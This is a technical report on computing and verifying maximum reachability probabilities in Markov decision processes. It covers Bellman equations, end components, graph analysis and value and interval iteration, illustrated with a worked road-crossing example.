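# Computing and verifying the probability of reaching a goal in Markov decision processes, under partial observation and in learned systems

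## Markov decision processes and the maximum probability of reaching a goal

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a system whose steps depend partly on choices and partly on chance. In each state, one or more actions are available, and each action leads to a next state drawn at random from a fixed probability distribution. Examples include a robot that picks a direction and sometimes slips, and a communication protocol that waits a random time before resending a message. This section covers the maximum reachability probability (Pmax), which is the highest probability, over all ways of choosing actions, that the system ever enters a given set of states. Pmax is the best achievable chance of success when those states are goals, and the worst-case risk when they are failures.

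Computing such numbers for verification is called probabilistic model checking. A model checker is a program that takes a model and a formal property and computes whether the property holds, or with what probability. In *The Revised Practitioner’s Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues identify two essential queries on MDPs: the worst-case probability that something bad happens, and the expected use of resources until a task is complete. Many complicated properties reduce to one of these.

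### Chains, choices and policies

A Markov chain is a simpler model in which each step is determined by chance, with no choice of action. It has a set of states and, for each state, a probability distribution over the next state. A path is an infinite sequence of states in which every step has positive probability. The probability of a finite stretch of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The probability of reaching a target set T is the sum of the probabilities of all finite stretches that enter T for the first time at their last state. There are countably many such stretches, so the sum is well defined, even though a single infinite path usually has probability zero.

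An MDP adds choices to a Markov chain. It consists of a finite set of states, a non-empty finite set of actions A(s) for each state s, and a distribution P(s, a, ·) over the next state for each state s and action a in A(s). The choice of action can represent a controller's decision. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues list other possibilities in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*: an environment whose behaviour is unknown, the order in which parallel processes run, and parts of a design that the modeller has left open.

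A policy is a rule that chooses the action. It is also called a strategy, a scheduler or, when its choices are assumed to be hostile, an adversary. In general, a policy can depend on the whole history so far and can choose actions at random. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy does not use randomness. All policies in this section have access to the true state, since hidden states require a separate theory. Once a policy is fixed, only chance remains, and the result is the induced Markov chain. For a memoryless policy, this chain has the same states as the MDP. For a policy with memory, each state of the chain is in general a whole history, so the chain can be infinite.

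### The crossing example

From here on, the example is a small MDP in which a traveller wants to cross a dangerous stretch of road. State A is the start, B is a lookout point, G is the far side (the goal) and F is an accident (failure). G and F are final, meaning that the system never leaves them.

| State | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | dash | G with probability 0.7, F with 0.3 |
| A | scout | B with certainty |
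| B | cross | G with probability 0.5, A with 0.3, F with 0.2 |
| B | back | A with certainty |

Under the policy "scout, then cross", the traveller scouts in A and crosses in B. In the induced Markov chain, the first attempt reaches G with probability 0.5. With probability 0.3 it ends back in A and the traveller starts again, so success at the second attempt has probability 0.3 · 0.5, at the third 0.3 · 0.3 · 0.5, and so on. The total probability of reaching G is 0.5 / (1 − 0.3) = 5/7, about 0.714, compared with 0.7 for dashing. Under the policy "scout, then back", the traveller moves between A and B forever and reaches G with probability 0.

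The example has only four memoryless deterministic policies, one for each pair of actions, so it is easy to compare them all. An MDP with n states and two actions in each has 2ⁿ such policies, so large MDPs require algorithms that avoid comparing every policy.

### Best case, worst case and safety

Pmax from a state s is the supremum, over all policies, of the probability of reaching T from s. Pmin is the corresponding infimum. For the goal in the crossing example, Pmax from A is 5/7 and Pmin is 0, because the traveller who walks to and fro forever never reaches the goal.

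Safety questions require the Pmax of reaching the bad states. If an unknown environment makes the choices, they may be unfavourable, so only a bound over all policies covers them. The same bound is useful when a controller makes the choices, since it holds for any controller installed later. In the crossing example, the Pmax of failure from A is 0.3, and "dash" attains it. A traveller starting from A therefore has an accident with probability at most 0.3, whatever policy they follow. The Pmin of failure is much less informative. It is 0 here, which shows only that some policy avoids accidents.

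The maximum probabilities of failure and success, 0.3 and 5/7, do not add up to 1 because they come from different policies, so neither can be found by subtracting the other from 1. A low risk of failure also does not imply that the traveller will arrive, since one who goes back and forth forever avoids accidents without reaching the goal.

### Writing the property down

Model checkers need the property in a formal language, and a common one is PCTL, probabilistic computation tree logic. Each state carries labels, such as *goal* or *failure*, and formulas combine the labels with operators on paths. The formula F φ, read "eventually φ", holds on a path if some state along it satisfies φ. The formula φ₁ U φ₂, read "φ₁ until φ₂", holds if some state along the path satisfies φ₂ and every state before it satisfies φ₁. "Eventually" is thus a special case of "until", with a φ₁ that is always true.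 (The operator F, for "future", has nothing to do with the state F of the crossing example, whose label is *failure*.)

The operator P compares a probability with a threshold. The formula P≤0.3 [F failure] holds in a state if, under every policy, the probability of eventually failing from there is at most 0.3. Because the formula covers every policy, checking an upper threshold means comparing it with Pmax, and checking a lower threshold means comparing it with Pmin. In state A, P≤0.3 [F failure] is true and P≥0.7 [F goal] is false. To check whether at least one policy reaches the goal with probability at least 0.7, we use ¬P<0.7 [F goal], which negates the claim that all policies stay below 0.7. Forejt and colleagues give a more realistic example, P<0.05 [F (sensor_fail1 ∧ sensor_fail2)], which requires the probability of both sensors ever being down at once to be less than 0.05.

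Tools also accept the query without a threshold, written Pmax=? [F goal], and return the number itself. This takes no extra computation, because the model checker has to compute the number anyway to compare it with a threshold. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, apply the query Pmax=? [¬hazard U goal] to a robot on a grid, which returns the highest probability of reaching the goal without first passing through the hazard. They distinguish verification, where a property must hold whatever choices are made, from synthesis, where the aim is to find one policy that achieves it. Pmax can be used for verification when the target is a failure, since it shows whether the probability of failure stays within a given bound under every policy. When the target is a goal, a policy that attains Pmax solves the synthesis problem.

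An "until" reduces to plain reachability if all actions in every state that satisfies neither φ₁ nor φ₂ are replaced by a self-loop. A path that violates φ₁ before reaching φ₂ then gets stuck, so the probability of reaching φ₂ in the changed model equals the probability of the "until" in the original.

### The Bellman equations

Enumerating policies is hopeless for large models, but the values of the states constrain one another. The value of a state is Pmax when the system starts there; write x(s) for it. A best first action followed by best behaviour from then on gives the best total, so the values satisfy the Bellman equations:

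- x(s) = 1 if s is in the target set T;
- x(s) = 0 if no policy can reach T from s;
- x(s) = max over a in A(s) of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) in all other states, where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

For the crossing example and the goal G they read:

- x(G) = 1 and x(F) = 0;
- x(A) = max { 0.7, x(B) };
- x(B) = max { 0.5 + 0.3 · x(A), x(A) }.

Setting x(A) = x(B) = 5/7 solves these equations. In A, scouting gives 5/7 and dashing gives 0.7, so scouting is better. In B, crossing gives 0.5 + 0.3 · 5/7 = 5/7. The equations for Pmin use min instead of max and set x to 0 in every state from which some policy avoids T altogether.

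The equations for the maximum can have several solutions, and Pmax is the least of them. The proof starts with the estimate 1 on the target and 0 everywhere else, and repeatedly applies the Bellman update, which replaces each state's estimate by the highest average of its successors' estimates over the available actions. After n updates, the estimate for s is the highest probability of reaching T from s within n steps, which grows with n and tends to Pmax. The update is also monotone, meaning that raising the input estimates never lowers the output. The starting estimate does not exceed any solution, so neither do the later estimates or their limit. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) derives the existence of a least solution from the Knaster–Tarski theorem about monotone functions. It uses the same theorem to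 show that if one Bellman update raises none of the numbers in a vector, each of them is an upper bound on the value of its state.

### Why a memoryless policy is enough

In a finite MDP, a single memoryless deterministic policy attains Pmax from every state. The supremum in the definition is therefore a maximum over a finite but very large set of policies, and a search for the best policy can ignore those that use memory or randomization.

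Intuitively, the best probability of reaching the goal depends only on the current state. A traveller who arrives at B for the third time faces the same probabilities as on the first visit, and there is no deadline, so acting differently on different visits gains nothing. Tossing a coin between two actions gains nothing either, since the result is a weighted average of their values and cannot exceed the larger one. In the example, a traveller who scouts and crosses once, and dashes if the attempt ends back in A, succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.71. Two attempts before the dash give 0.713. Each further attempt brings the probability closer to 5/7 without exceeding it.

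Choosing any action that attains the minimum in the Bellman equation in each state gives an optimal policy for Pmin. Forejt and colleagues warn that the maximum needs more care, because a policy that chooses maximising actions may not be optimal. In state B of the crossing example, "cross" and "back" both have the value 5/7. A policy that scouts in A and goes back in B therefore uses a maximising action in every state, yet it reaches the goal with probability 0.

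The remedy is to choose, among the maximising actions of each state, one that begins a shortest route to the target using only maximising actions. Every state with a positive value has such a route. If some group of these states had none, one could lower all their values by the same small factor without any update raising them again, so the original values would not be the least solution. Under the resulting policy, the average value of the current state stays the same from step to step. With probability 1, the system ends up either in the target, where the value is 1, or among states of value 0, because from every other state it has a fixed positive chance of reaching the target within a bounded number of steps. The probability of reaching the target therefore equals the value of the starting state.

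All this assumes there is no time limit. If the traveller has three steps, the best plan from A is to scout, then cross, then dash if the attempt to cross leads back to A. This plan succeeds with probability 0.71, but it uses different actions in A at different times. The best memoryless deterministic policy is to dash at once, which succeeds with probability 0.7.

### What changes without discounting

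Operations research, planning and reinforcement learning also use MDPs, but usually with a different objective from reachability. In those fields, a policy earns rewards, and a reward earned n steps from now is multiplied by γⁿ, for some discount factor γ below 1. Reachability has no discount factor, so an accident in step 1,000 counts as much as one in step 1.

Discounting can change which policy is best. Suppose the traveller receives a reward of 1 for arriving at G, and each step is discounted by γ = 0.95. Dashing then has value 0.95 · 0.7 = 0.665, while "scout, then cross" has value only about 0.619 because it takes longer. Dashing has the higher discounted value despite its lower probability of arrival, and this remains true until γ exceeds roughly 0.989. One can pick γ closer to 1, but how close it must be depends on the model.

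Discounting also makes the mathematics much easier. With a discount factor γ, the Bellman update is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the largest difference between any two vectors of estimates by at most γ. There is therefore only one solution, repeated updates approach it from any starting point, and the size of the last change gives a bound on the remaining error. These guarantees don't carry over to the undiscounted update. In the crossing example, suppose one estimate assigns 0.8 to both A and B, and another assigns 0.9 to both. The undiscounted update leaves each estimate unchanged, so the difference between them stays at 0.1.

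Hartmanns and colleagues describe how the lack of discounting affects value iteration, which repeats the Bellman update. The method runs in polynomial time for every fixed discount factor, but without discounting it takes exponential time in the worst case, and deciding when to stop is considerably harder. Much of the literature on Pmax exists because the problem has no discount factor.

### Running an automaton beside the model

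Many requirements concern the order of events, and no set of states captures them directly. Forejt and colleagues work through the example "The system issues a warning before it shuts down". Whether a shutdown is acceptable depends on whether a warning came first, which the model's state may not record.

The standard solution keeps the missing information in a finite automaton that reads the actions as they occur. For this requirement, the automaton needs three states: a warning came first, a shutdown came first, or neither has occurred yet. The model and the automaton are then combined into a product, an MDP whose states are pairs of a model state and an automaton state. Because the automaton is deterministic, each path of the model corresponds to exactly one path of the product, and the probabilities stay the same. A path violates the requirement exactly when it reaches a pair whose automaton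 state is "a shutdown came first".

When the system in Forejt and colleagues' model detects a problem, it has a 0.8 probability of issuing the warning before it shuts down and a 0.2 probability of shutting down immediately. The Pmax of the error states in the product is 0.2, so the guaranteed probability of meeting the requirement is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. In general, the minimum probability of satisfying such a safety property is one minus the maximum probability of reaching an error state in the product.

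Linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for properties of infinite paths, can express requirements such as "the robot returns to its charger again and again". No finite part of a path can show whether such a requirement holds, so the automaton must accept or reject a path according to which automaton states recur forever. The target in the product becomes the set of regions where a policy can remain indefinitely while the right automaton states keep recurring. Computing the maximum probability of reaching such a region is again a Pmax problem. The automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though in practice the formula and the automaton are usually far smaller than the model. The best policy is memoryless in the product, but in the original model it needs finite memory to store the automaton's current state.

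### From operations research to model checkers

*The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*, by Baier, Hermanns and Katoen, recounts that Richard Bellman introduced MDPs in 1957 with a problem about a machine that may turn out defective items or break down, where the owner must decide when to inspect and when to repair. Researchers in operations research and control theory adopted the model. In the 1980s computer scientists began using it to prove randomised programs correct, which had turned out to be difficult when several processes run at the same time. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe this as the start of probabilistic model checking. Baier and colleagues give most prominence to the work of Courcoubetis and Yannakakis in the early 1990s. PCTL began as a logic for Markov chains, and Bianco and de Alfaro (1995), in *Model checking of probabilistic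 and nondeterministic systems*, extended its use to MDPs. This report refers repeatedly to three model checkers. PRISM appeared around 2002 and is still under development, Storm is about ten years old, and mcsta is part of the Modest toolset.

A model checker typically starts from a compact description in a modelling language and expands it into an explicit list of states and transitions. It then simplifies the model and solves the Bellman equations to find the maximum probability of reaching the goal. On request, it also returns a policy that achieves this probability. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, demonstrate this on First Orchard, a cooperative board game for small children. The players must pick four pieces of each of four kinds of fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. A die decides which fruit they pick or whether the raven advances,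 and the players choose the fruit only when the die shows a basket.

The game has around 22,500 states. Storm computes Pmax=? [F "PlayersWon"] as 0.6314, so even perfect players lose more than a third of their games. Volk and colleagues also searched for a winning policy simple enough to write down, and found one that always takes whichever kind of fruit has the most left. They fixed an optimal policy, built its induced Markov chain, and used it to compute that the players pick all the cherries before the raven arrives with probability 0.773. A policy chosen only to maximize this probability achieves 0.912.

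## Graph analysis: certain outcomes and end components

Some of the values in the Bellman equations do not depend on the exact probabilities, so a model checker examines the graph of the MDP before doing any arithmetic. For every action in state s that leads to state s′ with positive probability, the graph has an arrow from s to s′ labelled with that action. From this graph alone, the checker can determine which states can never reach the target, which can reach it with certainty, and where a policy can circle forever. Forejt and colleagues point out that this analysis saves time and reduces rounding errors, because states with value 0 or 1 need no numerical computation.

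### States that cannot reach the target

A backward search from the target T finds the states with Pmax equal to 0:

1. Start with a set R that contains only the states of T.
2. Add every state that has at least one action with at least one possible successor in R.
3. Repeat step 2 until R stops growing. The states outside R have Pmax = 0.

In the crossing example with goal G, the search starts with R = {G}. It adds A because "dash" can lead to G, and B because "cross" can. It never adds F because the system cannot leave F, so F is the only state with Pmax = 0. This is correct because every state in R has a route to G, and a policy that follows the route succeeds with positive probability. From a state outside R, every action leads only to states outside R, so no policy can reach G.

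If step 2 instead adds a state to R only when each of its actions has a possible successor in R, the states left outside R are those with Pmin = 0. For goal G, no state joins, because "scout" in A and "back" in B both avoid G, so A, B and F have Pmin = 0. With these zeros fixed, the Bellman equations for Pmin have a single solution, but those for Pmax can still have several after their own zeros are fixed.

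### States that can reach the target for certain

To have Pmax = 1, a state needs more than a route to the target. It needs a policy that never risks entering a state from which success is uncertain. Since those states are not known in advance, the search starts with all states as candidates and removes them in rounds:

1. Let C, the set of candidates, contain all states.
2. Start with R = T. Add every state that has an action whose possible successors all lie in C, with at least one of them in R. Repeat until R stops growing.
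3. If R differs from C, replace C by R and return to step 2. If they are equal, R contains exactly the states with Pmax = 1.

For the goal G, the first round is the same as the plain backward search and leaves C = {A, B, G}. In the second round, "dash" and "cross" no longer qualify, because both can lead to F. "Scout" leads only to B and "back" only to A, and neither state is in R, so R remains {G}. The third round gives the same set. Only G has Pmax = 1, and the values of A and B must be calculated.

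In Forejt and colleagues' running example, by contrast, the first round keeps every state when success is the target, so Pmax is 1 everywhere. A system can attempt a task by a safe procedure, which succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to the start, or by a risky procedure, which succeeds or fails with probability 0.5 each. After a failure, it can reset. Pmax would still be 1 if each procedure succeeded with probability only 0.001, although the task would take much longer on average.

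The last round also gives a policy, which in each state takes the action that brought the state into R. This policy never leaves R. From any state in R, it reaches the target within n steps with probability at least p, where n is the number of states and p > 0 is a constant. The probability of not reaching the target within k · n steps is therefore at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which tends to 0 as k grows.

### End components

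An end component consists of a set of states and, for each of them, a non-empty set of actions. It must satisfy two conditions:

- The chosen actions lead only to states in the set.
- The chosen actions provide a path from every state in the set to every other.

A policy can therefore stay in an end component forever and keep visiting all of its states. In the crossing example, A and B form an end component with the actions "scout" and "back". "Dash" and "cross" do not belong to it, because they can lead outside. G and F each form a separate end component.

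An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it. If two end components overlap, combining them gives a larger end component, so each state lies in at most one maximal end component. *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018) describes end components as a generalisation of two older notions. They are the strongly connected parts of a graph when the process involves no chance, and when it involves no choices, they are the sets of states that a Markov chain never leaves once it has entered them and in which every state keeps recurring.

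*The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (Le Roux and Pérez, 2017) notes that all states in an end component have the same Pmax. Inside the component, a policy can get from any state A to any other state B with probability 1, and then follow an optimal policy from B. Pmax at A is therefore at least Pmax at B, and the same argument applies from B to A.

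### Finding the maximal end components

The standard algorithm uses strongly connected components (SCCs). An SCC is a largest possible set of states in which the arrows provide a path from every state to every other. Unlike an end component, it may rely on actions that can also lead outside. Hartmanns, Kohlen and Lammich (2025), in *Efficient Formally Verified Maximal End Component Decomposition for MDPs*, describe the following procedure:

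1. Compute the SCCs of the graph.
2. Record each SCC that no action can leave as a maximal end component, and remove it.
3. In the remaining SCCs, delete every action that can lead outside its SCC.
4. Repeat until no states remain.

In the crossing example, the SCCs are {A, B}, {G} and {F}. The algorithm records {G} and {F}, then deletes "dash" and "cross". In the next round, "scout" and "back" still connect A and B, and no remaining action leaves the pair, so the algorithm records {A, B}.

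The repetition matters because a deletion can break an SCC apart. Suppose "back" did not exist. A and B would still form an SCC, since "cross" returns to A with probability 0.3. But "cross" can also leave the pair, so the algorithm would delete it, and B would have no route back to A. The two states would then fall into separate SCCs, and neither could belong to an end component with the other. (Some definitions count a single state without remaining actions as a trivial end component, which is harmless.)

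Every finite graph has at least one SCC without outgoing arrows, so each round removes at least one and the procedure always ends. In the worst case it needs many rounds. *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (2019) gives a randomised algorithm whose expected running time is nearly proportional to the number of arrows. Model checkers tend to use simpler methods. Hartmanns, Kohlen and Lammich proved the standard algorithm correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which was the first machine-checked proof for this problem. They derived an implementation for mcsta that runs about as fast as the unverified code it replaced.

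Some model checkers store sets of states in a compressed form, as binary decision diagrams, and process whole sets at once. *INTERLEAVE* (Bansal and Singh, 2025) speeds up the search for end components in this representation by deleting actions earlier. Its algorithm picks a state v and computes the set of all states reachable from v. If an action of a state outside this set can lead into it, the action cannot belong to any end component, because no path leads back to that state. The algorithm deletes such actions without waiting for the full list of SCCs. With a limit of 240 seconds, it solved 19 more of 368 benchmark models than the best earlier method. On the 149 models that both methods solved, it was 3.81 times as fast on average.

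### Why end components cause false solutions

For the goal G, the Bellman equations of the crossing example are x(A) = max { 0.7, x(B) } and x(B) = max { 0.5 + 0.3 · x(A), x(A) }. Each of x(A) and x(B) must be at least as large as the other, so both equal some value c. The equation for A holds if c is at least 0.7. The equation for B holds if 0.5 + 0.3c is at most c, which means c is at least 5/7. Every c from 5/7 to 1 therefore solves the equations, but only 5/7 is the true Pmax.

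A value of 0.9 satisfies the equations through circular reasoning. A has value 0.9 because the traveller can scout and reach B, and B has value 0.9 because the traveller can go back to A. The equations do not require the traveller to leave this loop. Without "back", A and B would not form an end component, and 5/7 would be the only solution.

The same loop makes "back" tie with "cross" at the true value of 5/7, even though a policy that scouts and goes back never reaches the goal. With the false value of 0.9, "back" looks better, since "cross" gives only 0.5 + 0.3 · 0.9 = 0.77. Forejt and colleagues avoid choosing "back" by recording a policy during repeated Bellman updates from 0 and changing an action only when another is strictly better. In B, the first update selects "cross". The estimate for A stays below 5/7, so "back" never becomes strictly better and the policy keeps "cross".

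Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, observe that the false solutions do little harm in practice to updates that start from 0, because these updates approach the least solution. The false solutions do affect methods that also need an upper bound, because estimates of 1 for A and B would never fall. Ashok, Brázdil and colleagues (2018), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes*, give an example in which the upper bound stays at 1 although the true value is 0.5.

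### Merging an end component into one state

Since all states of an end component have the same Pmax, one state can stand for all of them. The merged state keeps every action that can leave the component and drops those that only move around inside it. If no actions remain and the component contains no target state, the merged state has value 0. In the crossing example, A and B become a single state M:

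| State | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| M | dash | G with probability 0.7, F with 0.3 |
| M | cross | G with probability 0.5, M with 0.3, F with 0.2 |

"Scout" and "back" have disappeared, and the only remaining equation is x(M) = max { 0.7, 0.5 + 0.3 · x(M) }. The value 0.7 does not solve it, because the second term would then be 0.71. The second term must therefore be the maximum, so the only solution is now x(M) = 0.5 / 0.7 = 5/7.

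*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) gives a machine-checked proof that merging preserves Pmax. Merging cannot lower the value, because it only shortens paths. To show that merging cannot raise the value either, the proof translates an optimal policy of the merged MDP back to the original. If the policy uses an action that belongs to a particular state of the component, the traveller first moves to that state, reaching it with probability 1, and then takes the action. "Cross" in M becomes "scout in A, then cross in B". If the policy dashes in M, a traveller who starts at B first goes back to A and then dashes.

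Kohlen and colleagues also show why the merged equations have only one solution. Once the states that no policy can leave are made final and pure self-loops are removed from the other states, every policy eventually reaches a final state with probability 1. Let η be the smallest transition probability, and let I be a number of steps within which every policy has some chance of reaching a final state from any state. That chance is at least ηᴵ, so after k · I steps the system has reached a final state with probability at least 1 − (1 − ηᴵ)ᵏ. In the merged example, η is 0.2 and I is 1. The final states have fixed values of 0 or 1, and the influence of the values a solution gives to other states shrinks to 0 as k grows.

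Hartmanns and Kaminski note that merging end components changes the structure of the MDP and so takes more memory than marking states with value 0 or 1. Computing Pmin requires only a simpler step, which assigns value 0 to every state in an end component without a target, because a policy can stay in such a component forever.

Merging end components also simplifies the problem when the probabilities are unknown. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) studies how to learn an optimal policy from a simulator without estimating the transition probabilities. It considers only MDPs whose non-final states lie in no end component, as a step toward the general case, since merging can convert any MDP to this form.

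### Solving one component at a time

SCCs also help divide the numerical work. Once the system leaves an SCC, it cannot return, so the SCCs can be put in a topological order, in which every arrow between two of them points forward. The values in an SCC depend only on its own states and on later SCCs. A model checker can therefore solve the last SCC first and work backwards, treating the values it has already computed as constants.

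Suppose the traveller has to cross three dangerous stretches in a row, each like the original one and each starting where the previous one ends. The last stretch has value 5/7. The far side of the middle stretch therefore has value 5/7 instead of 1, so the middle stretch has value (5/7)², and the first has (5/7)³, about 0.364. The model checker solves three problems with two unknowns each instead of one problem with six.

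*Fast Verified SCCs for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hartmanns, Kohlen and Lammich) names this approach as one reason model checkers can handle tens to hundreds of millions of states within minutes on an ordinary desktop computer. It works with any method for solving the individual SCCs. It helps most when a model has many SCCs of similar size, and little when one SCC contains almost all the states.

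### Essential states and the never-worse relation

Other reductions also use only the edges of the graph. If every path from a state leads to the same later state within a bounded number of steps under any policy, the two states have the same value. A model checker can then remove the earlier state and keep only the essential states, those that no other state can replace in this way.

The never-worse relation is more general. A state t is never worse than a state s if its Pmax is at least as high for every choice of positive probabilities on the arrows. States that are never worse than each other can be merged, and some inferior actions can then be removed. The relation covers states with value 0 or 1, end components and essential states as special cases. (Bisimulation, by contrast, merges states by comparing the actual probabilities.)

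Le Roux and Pérez proved that deciding the never-worse relation is coNP-complete, even for Markov chains, so an efficient algorithm for all cases is unlikely. They also gave rules that find part of the relation in polynomial time. These rules extend an earlier method, whose prototype greatly reduced the size of some of PRISM's benchmark models. Hartmanns and colleagues know of no model checker that implements the full relation.

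## Value iteration and how to know when to stop

Value iteration approximates Pmax by repeating the Bellman update. Its estimates approach the true values from below but generally never reach them, so the program needs a rule for when to stop. For a long time, model checkers stopped as soon as the estimates hardly changed, which can give a probability that is far too low. Later variants also compute an upper bound, which limits how large the remaining error can be. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes value iteration as the method of choice in most modern tools because it scales well in practice.

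### The algorithm

1. Find the states with Pmax = 0 by graph analysis and fix their value at 0.
2. Give every target state the estimate 1 and every other state the estimate 0.
3. For each state whose value is not fixed, compute the best average of its successors' estimates over the available actions.
4. Repeat step 3 until a stopping rule applies.

In the crossing example, the update sets A to max { 0.7, x(B) } and B to max { 0.5 + 0.3 · x(A), x(A) }, where x(A) and x(B) are the previous estimates:

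| Update | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.713 |
| 5 | 0.713 | 0.713 |

The true value of both states is 5/7, about 0.7143. From here on, every second update multiplies the error by 0.3, the probability that an attempt to cross leads back to A.

Many programs use a variant called Gauss-Seidel value iteration, which overwrites each estimate immediately instead of keeping the old ones until the round ends. If it updates A before B, the first round gives 0.7 for A and then 0.5 + 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.71 for B. A reaches 0.713 in the third round instead of the fifth. The method also stores only one list of estimates.

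All these estimates are lower bounds, which is reassuring only when the target is a goal. An estimate of 0.713 for reaching the far side means that some plan achieves at least that probability. If the target is a failure, an estimate of 0.25 means that the worst-case risk is at least 0.25, so the risk could still exceed a limit of 0.3.

### Why small changes are not enough

The usual rule is to stop when no state's estimate changes by more than a threshold, often 10⁻⁶, in one update. The rule must cover every state because some estimates can stay the same while others are still changing. In the table, A has the same estimate after the first and second updates while B's is still rising. Even when every change is below the threshold, the error can still be large.

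Suppose a state leads to the goal with probability 10⁻⁷, to failure with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise back to itself. One of the two outcomes eventually occurs, and they are equally likely, so the true value is 0.5. The first update raises the estimate from 0 to 10⁻⁷. This change is below the threshold, so the program stops and reports 10⁻⁷.

Some programs divide the change by the new estimate and compare this relative change with the threshold. In the example, they stop after about 912,000 updates with an estimate near 0.083, one sixth of the true value. A smaller threshold would help here, but the same problem would return if the transition probabilities were smaller.

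With a discount factor of 0.95, the remaining error would be at most 19 times the last change. In the one-state example, the error is about five million times the last change, and no fixed factor bounds the error in every undiscounted model. Hartmanns and Kaminski write that the threshold generally has no formal relation to the final error.

The problem also occurs in real tools. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran PRISM and Storm on a small MDP whose true Pmax is 0.75. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, both returned 0.7248, and with 10⁻⁸ the result was 0.7497. In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, Baier, Klein and colleagues used an MDP with 41 states and a correct answer of 0.5. PRISM returned about 0.1943, and the model checker MRMC returned 0. The same paper also reports inaccurate results on standard benchmarks.

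An example by Hartmanns and colleagues shows how a choice of actions can make the error harder to notice. A player starts between two chains of states, one ending at the goal and the other at failure. "Jump" ends the game with an equal chance of either outcome. From the start, "move" takes the player into either chain with probability 0.5. From a state in a chain, it takes the player one state further or back to the start, also with probability 0.5 each. The best policy jumps only in the last state before failure and reaches the goal with probability 2/3.

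Value iteration first assigns every state the value 0.5, which is the value of jumping. The benefit of moving appears next to the goal and then spreads back towards the start, halving with each state. With chains of length 20, the changes fall below the threshold before the benefit noticeably affects the value at the start. Storm and mcsta both reported 0.500, which looks plausible but is the value of a suboptimal policy.

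### Interval iteration

Haddad and Monmege (2014) proposed interval iteration, which runs a second value iteration from above:

1. Merge each end component into one state, and fix the values of the final states at 0 or 1.
2. Give every other state the lower estimate 0 and the upper estimate 1.
3. Apply the Bellman update to the lower estimates and, separately, to the upper ones.
4. Stop when the two differ by less than 2ε in every state, where ε is the permitted error, and return the midpoint.

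In the merged crossing example, the update for M is max { 0.7, 0.5 + 0.3 · x(M) }:

| Update | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.713 | 0.722 |
| 4 | 0.7139 | 0.7166 |

For ε = 0.005, the method stops after the third update and returns 0.7175. The true value lies between 0.713 and 0.722, so the error is at most 0.0045.

The bounds are correct because the update is monotone and leaves the true values unchanged. The lower estimates start below the true values and the upper ones start above them, and each update preserves this order. Both sequences converge to solutions of the Bellman equations. After merging, the equations have only one solution, so both sequences converge to the same values.

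Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, also showed how fast the method converges. After n updates, the gap between the bounds is at most the highest probability, over all policies, that the system has reached neither the target nor a state of value 0 after n steps. In a merged model, this probability is at most (1 − ηᴵ)ᵏ after k · I steps, with η and I as before. Interval iteration can in principle give the exact answer when all transition probabilities are fractions, because Pmax is then a fraction whose denominator has a known limit, and a narrow enough interval contains only one such fraction. Hartmanns and colleagues note that this takes far too long in practice.

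Interval iteration is slow when the system rarely leaves a loop. In the one-state example, it needs about 66 million updates for ε = 10⁻⁶. On Quatmann and Katoen's MDP, where PRISM and Storm had returned 0.7248, interval iteration gave a correct answer in both tools but took roughly 300,000 iterations.

Expected costs pose another difficulty because they have no natural upper limit, whereas probabilities cannot exceed 1. Baier and colleagues obtain a starting value by bounding the expected number of visits to each state. Such bounds tend to be very high, so the upper estimates must decrease a lot to get close to the true cost.

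### Sound value iteration

Quatmann and Katoen's method, sound value iteration, needs no upper starting value and handles slow loops much better. (Interval iteration is sound too, despite the name.) It is easiest to understand in a Markov chain. For each undecided state s, the program computes two numbers:

- reachₖ(s), the probability of reaching the target within k steps;
- stayₖ(s), the probability of still being undecided after k steps.

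Suppose the value of every undecided state lies between ℓ and u. A path that reaches the target after more than k steps must first be in some undecided state after k steps, and its chance of success from there is between ℓ and u. The value x(s) therefore satisfies

reachₖ(s) + stayₖ(s) · ℓ ≤ x(s) ≤ reachₖ(s) + stayₖ(s) · u.

The same inequality gives u. Let v be the highest value of any undecided state. That state satisfies v ≤ reachₖ + stayₖ · v, so v ≤ reachₖ / (1 − stayₖ). This state is not known in advance, so the program takes the largest such ratio over all undecided states as u. By the same argument, the smallest ratio is a valid ℓ.

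In the one-state example, reach₁ is 10⁻⁷ and stay₁ is 1 − 2 · 10⁻⁷. The ratio is 10⁻⁷ / (2 · 10⁻⁷) = 0.5, so one update gives the exact answer. The ratio is the sum of a geometric series in which the system tries again each time it remains undecided. In one of Quatmann and Katoen's Markov chains, the probability of reaching the target from the start within three steps is only 0.00003, but all the ratios are already 0.75, the correct value.

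In an MDP, both numbers also depend on the policy, and the procedure becomes:

1. Merge the end components. Set reach to 0 and stay to 1 for every undecided state.
2. In each undecided state, choose the action that maximises reach + stay · u, and update both numbers with it. While no u is known, choose the action that maximises stay.
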